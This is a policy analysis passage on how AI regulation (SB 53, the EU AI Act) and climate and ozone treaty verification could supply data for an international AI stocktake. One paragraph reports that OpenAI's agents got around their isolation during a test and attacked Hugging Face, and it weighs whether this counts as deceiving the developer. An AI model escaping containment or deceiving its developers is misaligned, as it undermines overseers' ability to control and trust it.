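Two laws aim more directly at the information a stocktake needs. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice details how companies can comply. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

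| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Who receives reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A summary of the training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce risk |
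| What only officials see | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Incident reports, full safety documents, and technical files on request |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |

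The EU's technical files would fill the largest gap in the trackers' data. They must include the computing power used to train the model, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. The AI Office can demand these figures, but they don't become public. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report exactly how much computing power they used, although a company that accepts its duties under the law implies that it has passed 10^26 operations.

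SB 53 is stronger than the EU's rules on models that companies use internally. Large developers must send California a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The EU's duties mostly depend on a company placing a model on the EU market, so they cover Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe. The Hiroshima questionnaire excludes those developers.

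Both laws leave companies to decide, at least at first, whether an event counts. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a hard case under SB 53. Losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury, and the attack apparently caused neither. A model deceiving its developer also counts if the deception subverts the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents got around their isolation during a test of something else, but a company could dispute whether they used deception or raised the risk enough. California's incident figures will therefore depend on how companies read the definition.

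The EU can impose much larger penalties than California. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which totaled $17 billion. The EU's limit depends on the previous year's revenue, so a fine on Anthropic could reach about $140 million in 2026. In 2027 the limit will exceed $500 million, based on that third quarter alone. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

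Public documents let people other than regulators look for breaches. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September 2026 of failing to publish risk assessments, it could compare OpenAI's written commitments with what was on OpenAI's website. A watchdog couldn't do the same for the confidential reports, because it wouldn't know whether they existed. SB 53 partly addresses this problem in published documents. A company can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later find out whether a redaction had hidden a bad result.

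### Can a regulator pass the data on?

Neither law expressly allows regulators to send a company's confidential data to the UN panel or any other international assessment. California's officials may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The EU can exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under an agreement that protects it, but a scientific panel isn't a regulator.

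Regulators can share summaries that don't identify anyone. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year, and the UN panel could use the first one in its 2027 report if it is published in time. Companies can also give an assessor a copy of what they sent the regulator, since the confidentiality rules bind officials. An assessor conducting a stocktake could ask every large developer for the same EU technical file. Companies could still refuse, but they would find it harder to claim that the request was too much work. A company would also take a risk by giving the assessor different numbers from those it gave a regulator that can fine it.

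### Publishing only the total

Statistical offices have long dealt with companies that will report a number only if competitors can't see it. They collect the figures in confidence and publish totals. The US Census Bureau, for example, may use a business's answers only for statistics and may not publish anything that identifies the business. Bureau employees who disclose the answers can go to prison.

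A published total can reveal individual firms' figures. Suppose three firms have 60, 38 and 2 units of computing power, and a statistical office publishes the total of 100. The largest firm can subtract its own 60 and learn that the other two hold 40 together. If it knows that one of them is tiny, it can guess that the other has nearly 40. The firm with 38 can make a proportionally closer guess about the largest firm, because it knows that the other two hold 62 together and that the largest has most of it.

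Statistical offices use tests to catch such cases before publication. Under one of them, the *p% rule*, a total is unsafe if

total − largest − second largest < p% × largest

The left side is the total held by all the smaller firms. Without them, the second-largest firm could calculate the largest firm's figure exactly. In the example, the smaller firms hold 2 units and 10% of the largest figure is 6, so with p set at 10, the office shouldn't publish the total.

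A combined total for the leading American developers would easily pass the confidentiality test. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 add up to 6.13 million H100-equivalents. Removing the two largest leaves 2.81 million, far more than 10% of OpenAI's 1.74 million. OpenAI would learn very little about its closest rival, Google DeepMind, which Epoch AI already estimates to have between 1.01 and 2.55 million. Even if OpenAI subtracted its own chips from an exact total and treated Epoch AI's ranges for the other three companies as firm limits, it could lower the top of DeepMind's range only to 2.39 million. Commercial secrecy is therefore a weak reason for these five companies to refuse to contribute to a combined figure.

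The method works much less well when an assessor breaks the total down. A figure for European developers might amount to little more than Mistral's. Changes in membership also reveal individual figures. If the total is 100 for five companies and 112 after a sixth joins, and nothing else has changed, the sixth company's figure is 12. If three firms total 100 and one goes public and has to publish its figure of 60, everybody, not just that firm, can work out that the other two total 40. Anthropic's filings have this effect on any combined revenue figure that includes Anthropic's.

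Publishing a range can protect companies in some of these cases. If the office gives the total as "between 90 and 110", the firm with 60 learns only that the others have between 30 and 50. Wide ranges can still be informative for fast-growing quantities. For example, ranges in which the top is twice the bottom would clearly show the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, but they would be of little use for a quantity that changed by 5% a year.

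Another option is to delay disclosure, because last year's computing power figures are less useful to a competitor than this year's. Delay would suit an assessment that governments hold every few years and that looks mainly at trends, but it would work poorly for incident reports, since other developers may need to fix the same weakness within days.

Somebody still has to see the individual figures, check them and add them up. For an international total, that could be a small secretariat with legal protection for its files, strong computer security and staff who face penalties for leaks. Companies may trust such a body more than a rival country's regulator, but it would also be an attractive target for spies. Cryptography can reduce that danger. In one method, each company splits its number into random parts that add up to it and gives each participant one part. Each participant then publishes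 the sum of the parts it holds, and those sums add up to the total without anyone seeing another company's number. Employers in Boston have used a similar method to combine data on men's and women's pay. The method can't stop a company from entering a false number, and it makes a false number harder to find afterwards, so a secretariat that used it would need auditors to check each company's figure first.

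Companies may report the same incident to both California and the EU. If each regulator publishes only an anonymised incident total, a secretariat that adds the totals will count that incident twice and be unable to find the duplicate. Regulators could avoid this by having companies put the same random code on every report about an incident, and by giving the secretariat the codes without the companies' names.

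## How climate and ozone treaties check reported emissions

Companies that report figures about AI often have reasons to make them look good, a problem that climate and ozone officials have dealt with in government reports for more than 30 years. Governments report their greenhouse gas emissions under the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, they report their production and use of nearly 100 chemicals. Scientists can check some of these reports by sampling the air, which revealed a serious violation in 2018. The United States, one of the largest members of the climate agreements, has stopped submitting regular emissions reports.

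### How a country calculates its emissions

Nobody can put a meter on every chimney and exhaust pipe in a country. Officials calculate emissions instead, following guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. For each activity, they multiply the amount of activity by an emission factor, which is the average emission per unit:

10 million tonnes of coal burned × 2.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of coal = 24 million tonnes of CO2

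A national greenhouse gas inventory adds up estimates for many activities, each calculated by multiplying the amount of activity by an average emission factor. Officials can use the IPCC's default factors, work out their own, or use measurements from individual plants instead. The method works well for CO2 from fuel, because the carbon content of fuel is well known and governments count fuel carefully in order to tax it. It works much less well for methane from gas wells, where a few large leaks can account for much of the total and an average factor may miss them.

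For fuel, IPCC (2006) also describes a second calculation, the Reference Approach, as an independent check. Officials calculate the national supply by adding the fuel a country produced and imported, then subtracting what it exported or stored. If the supply was 100 million tonnes of coal but power stations and factories reported burning only 90 million, officials must explain the difference. The same government compiles both totals, so the check isn't fully independent. But customs officers and power companies keep separate records, and the countries that sold the coal have records too.

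Inventory rules also handle changes in method better than most AI trackers do. A country that improves its method has to recalculate earlier years, so that better counting doesn't look like a rise in emissions. By contrast, when METR changed its tasks, it could retest only 14 of its 33 older models.

### What expert reviewers can and can't do

Members of the Paris Agreement submit a report every two years, with an emissions inventory in it or alongside it. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) describes three phases: the report, a review by technical experts, and a session in which governments consider one another's progress. The results feed into the global stocktake. Governments set the rules for this process in a decision that the UNFCCC publishes, and they must review those rules for the first time by 2028.

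Governments also nominate the reviewers, who must complete a training programme. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Experts gear up for new wave of climate reports under Paris Agreement* reports a pressing need for more reviewers, because the agreement extends the reporting requirements to all its members. Experts can't take part in reviewing a country if they acknowledge a potential conflict of interest involving it.

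A review team compares the report with the rules, looks for missing sources and unexplained jumps, and sends the government questions. It then publishes its findings and recommendations for the next report. This is a good way to catch a wrong emission factor or a forgotten industry.

The reviewers can't enter a factory, take their own measurements or replace the government's figure with a better one. The rules also forbid them to make political judgements or assess whether a country's target and policies are adequate. A compliance committee can contact a government that fails to report, but it can't impose a penalty.

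Under the UNFCCC's *Code of Practice and Procedures for handling of confidential information*, a country can also designate inventory data as confidential and merge them into a larger total to protect business or military information. Reviewers may request access to the details. The UN's scientific panel on AI has no comparable procedure.

Reviewers are therefore much better at finding mistakes than lies. If a government left an illegal factory out of every table, the tables would still be consistent, and the review team might have nothing to question.

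### Testing reports against the air

Air samples can reveal such a factory if it emits the right kind of gas. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5,000 units of a long-lived gas, and natural processes destroy 2% of it, or 100 units, each year. If the total falls by 60 units in a year, people must have emitted 40. If it falls by only 40, they must have emitted 60, regardless of what their governments reported. To find out where the gas came from, scientists need stations closer to the source. They combine the readings with weather records to work out which regions the air passed over.

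Reported and measured emissions can differ widely, as they do for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is mainly a by-product of making a refrigerant. An amendment to the Montreal Protocol requires countries to report and reduce HFC-23 emissions. According to *Expanding the Watch*, a World Meteorological Organization article (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026), known sources and reported reductions imply emissions of 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes in 2023, but atmospheric measurements imply about 14,200 tonnes, or four to nine times as much.

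Dulguerov and colleagues put the unexplained amount at 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes. EFCTC's *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), an industry association's summary of the evidence, gives 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes. Even the lowest of these figures is about two-thirds of the measured total, so the reports must be missing a large share of emissions.

Scientists need regional measurements, not just a global comparison, to identify which country's report is wrong. *Nations Still Emit Banned Climate Pollutant HFC-23 at High Levels. Now What?* (McKenna and Pike, 2025) describes a study that traced 40% of the HFC-23 emissions to eastern China.

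The method also works much better for some gases than for others. HFC-23 has almost no natural sources, while plants and oceans release and absorb far more CO2 than people emit by burning fuel. A country could understate its CO2 emissions by a few per cent without anyone being able to tell from air measurements.

### How scientists found the missing CFC-11

CFC-11 was once a common ingredient of insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end production by 2010, and governments had reported close to zero production in total since 2006. Old foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008. Scientists expected this stock to leak less as it ran down, so the amount in the air should have fallen faster each year.

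Instead, the fall in CFC-11 concentration slowed. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration dropped by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, from about 54,000 to 67,000.

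CFC-11 breaks down high in the atmosphere, so a change in air circulation could have slowed its destruction without any new emissions. Montzka and colleagues tested this with computer models and found that such changes might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by 50%, as would be expected if emissions in the north had risen.

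Montzka and colleagues concluded that the most likely cause was unreported new production. Another possible cause, the release of the gas from foam in demolished buildings, was less likely because the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years. The increase should also have begun in rich countries, which had used the most CFC-11 in the 1970s, but US emissions had fallen.

Autumn air samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii suggested that the extra CFC-11 came from eastern Asia. After 2012, samples high in CFC-11 also tended to be high in other industrial chemicals, and the air had come from that region. Hawaii was too far away to locate the source more precisely. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used two stations much closer to China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They found that eastern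 China's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This was at least 40–60% of the global increase, and it came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

By then, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found widespread illegal use of the chemical among Chinese foam makers. It investigated them in 2018, straight after the first study, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. The investigators could identify companies, which air samples couldn't do, but their visits couldn't have produced the estimate of global emissions that the samples gave.

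China tightened inspections and enforcement in 2018 and 2019, and emissions soon fell. The table uses later, slightly revised estimates in tonnes a year.

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise (2008–2012) | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| During the rise (global 2014–2018, China 2014–2017) | 69,000 | About 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

The timing suggests that publicity and enforcement worked. However, Chinese inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, far less than the measurements implied, so the official account of the violation is still incomplete. CFC-11 production was also higher than emissions, because foam holds the gas for decades. Estimates of unreported production range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year.

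### Why detection took five years, and where nobody was measuring

Scientists could notice the change because two networks, one run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the other an international research project called AGAGE, had measured CFC-11 since the 1970s. The treaty also made the result easy to interpret, since legal production should have been almost zero and any lasting rise in emissions needed an explanation. Even with these advantages, the first study was published five years after the increase began.

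Emissions measured by the stations near China accounted for only part of the global increase. Rigby and colleagues found no significant rise in other regions where stations could have detected one, but large parts of the world had no suitable stations. A 2020 report quoted in *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky* (2025), by the US environmental group NRDC, lists eastern Europe, most of Asia outside the east, and all of South America among the gaps. A factory in one of those regions could have added to the global total without anyone tracing it.

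Governments have been slow to fill these gaps. According to Dulguerov and colleagues, the treaty's members asked for options and costs in 2021 and for a map of possible sites in 2023. They did not advance pilot projects and funding until 2025. A presentation from UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, shows that officials were still evaluating sites that year, seven years after the discovery.

Existing stations also need continued funding. McKenna and Pike reported in May 2025 that the United States, which helps pay for the global network, might cut its support. If it did, other governments could lose some of their ability to check one another's reports.

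### The United States stops reporting

Wealthy members of the climate convention must submit a greenhouse gas inventory every April. The United States missed the deadline in 2025, although the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had prepared the inventory. The Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group, obtained it through a freedom of information request and published it in May. The EPA released no inventory in 2026 either, according to a post on the group's blog, *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas* (Lyon, 2026).

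A freedom of information request can obtain only records that already exist, and the EPA has proposed to stop collecting much of the data behind the inventory. About 8,200 emitters report to its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program each year, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026). In September 2025, the agency proposed to end reporting for 46 of the programme's 47 categories of emitters, with 2024 as the last year of data. The agency argues in *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) that no statute requires it to collect these figures outside the oil and gas industry.

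In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring oil and gas companies to report their emissions. But a 2025 law suspended that reporting until 2034, according to E&E News, so even a statute did not protect the data for long.

While EPA worked on the repeal, its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for 2025 reports from 31 March to 30 October 2026 and left the rest of the proposal for later decisions. The repeal was still pending in August, according to *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (Santarsiero and Braun, 2026). A seven-month delay can harm an assessment with a fixed publication date as much as a missing report would.

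Santarsiero and Braun report that many oil and gas companies publicly asked the EPA to keep the programme rather than repeal it, while the industry privately lobbied to weaken a new rule for calculating methane. One consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane would rise four- to tenfold under the rule, and another expected an increase of about 16%. A company's reported emissions could therefore jump even if its wells leaked no more than before. The industry's position suggests that companies may support disclosure in general but resist a change that would make their own figures more accurate.

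The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026. Earlier that month, President Trump had also ordered withdrawal from the climate convention. Leaving the convention takes a year from formal notice, so the country remains a member until at least January 2027. It therefore still had a legal duty to submit both inventories it missed.

### Who filled the gap

The University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability compiled its own inventory of American emissions for 2026. This keeps a national estimate available, but the university can't submit it on the government's behalf, so UN reviewers have no official report to examine. The university also can't order a factory to answer questions. If the EPA ends its programme, the university and everyone else who estimates American emissions will have to replace thousands of plants' reports with averages and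 older data.

Some states still collect emissions data. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *EPA Proposes to Eliminate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, lists six that require emissions reports or are phasing them in: California, Colorado, Illinois, New Jersey, New York and Oregon. Texas, which emits more than any other state, isn't one of them. California's new rules cover large companies that do business there, including many with headquarters elsewhere. These rules have also been delayed. *California delays emissions reporting deadline by 3 months* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay announced in June.

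Adding up the new Californian reports also wouldn't give an accurate national total, because companies must count their suppliers' and customers' emissions as well as their own. If a steel mill sells to a carmaker, the same tonne of CO2 can appear in both companies' reports.

Private trackers can cover places that have no official data. The best known is Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups and companies that estimates emissions from individual sites around the world. For some power stations, it uses satellite images of steam to estimate how much power the plant is generating, and then applies an emission factor. The software that interprets these images must be trained on plants with reliable official records. Satellite estimates can therefore extend official data to other places, but they become harder to calibrate if the official data disappear.

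None of these substitutes has the political standing of a government's own report. Other governments want a government to keep submitting its own figures because it can't easily dismiss them as somebody else's opinion, as it can with an estimate from a university or tracker.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Anyone with the right instruments can sample CFC-11 downwind of a factory, and the factory's owner can't recover the gas once it is released. AI developers also leave physical traces, and Epoch AI uses their chips, electricity and buildings to estimate how much computing power they have. But if two data centres have the same chips and use the same amount of electricity, one may be answering customers' questions while the other trains a model that can break into computer networks. An outside observer also can't tell from either building whether the developer ran its safety tests.

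The closest equivalent to an air sample in AI is an answer from a released model, so outsiders have nothing comparable for a model that a company never releases.

The ozone scientists also knew what level of emissions to expect. There were almost no legal reasons to make CFC-11, so any rise in emissions was suspicious. A new data centre is not suspicious in the same way, because companies have many legitimate reasons to build one. If governments agreed to ban all training runs above a certain size, a huge cluster with no known purpose would at least justify an inspection. But a developer could still carry out a banned run on chips that it claimed were serving customers, so inspectors would need to see the records inside the data centre.

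AI also leaves less time for checking. The CFC-11 study took five years, which was soon enough to prevent a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery. At the pace METR has measured, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would double eight to fifteen times in five years, so a check that took that long would describe systems that nobody used any more.

Another difference is that governments sign the emissions reports, although much of the information comes from companies, such as the 8,200 American emitters. A government can require a factory to report its emissions and punish it for lying, which no international body can do. An AI stocktake could work the same way if governments collected the figures from developers and passed on totals.

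The American case shows why relying on that chain alone is risky. The United States produces roughly an eighth of the world's CO2 from fossil fuels, so its failure to report leaves a serious but limited gap in the climate figures. But the five developers whose computing power Epoch AI estimates are all American. If they reported only through the US government, its decision to stop reporting could remove all five from an AI stocktake, even if they all wanted to continue.
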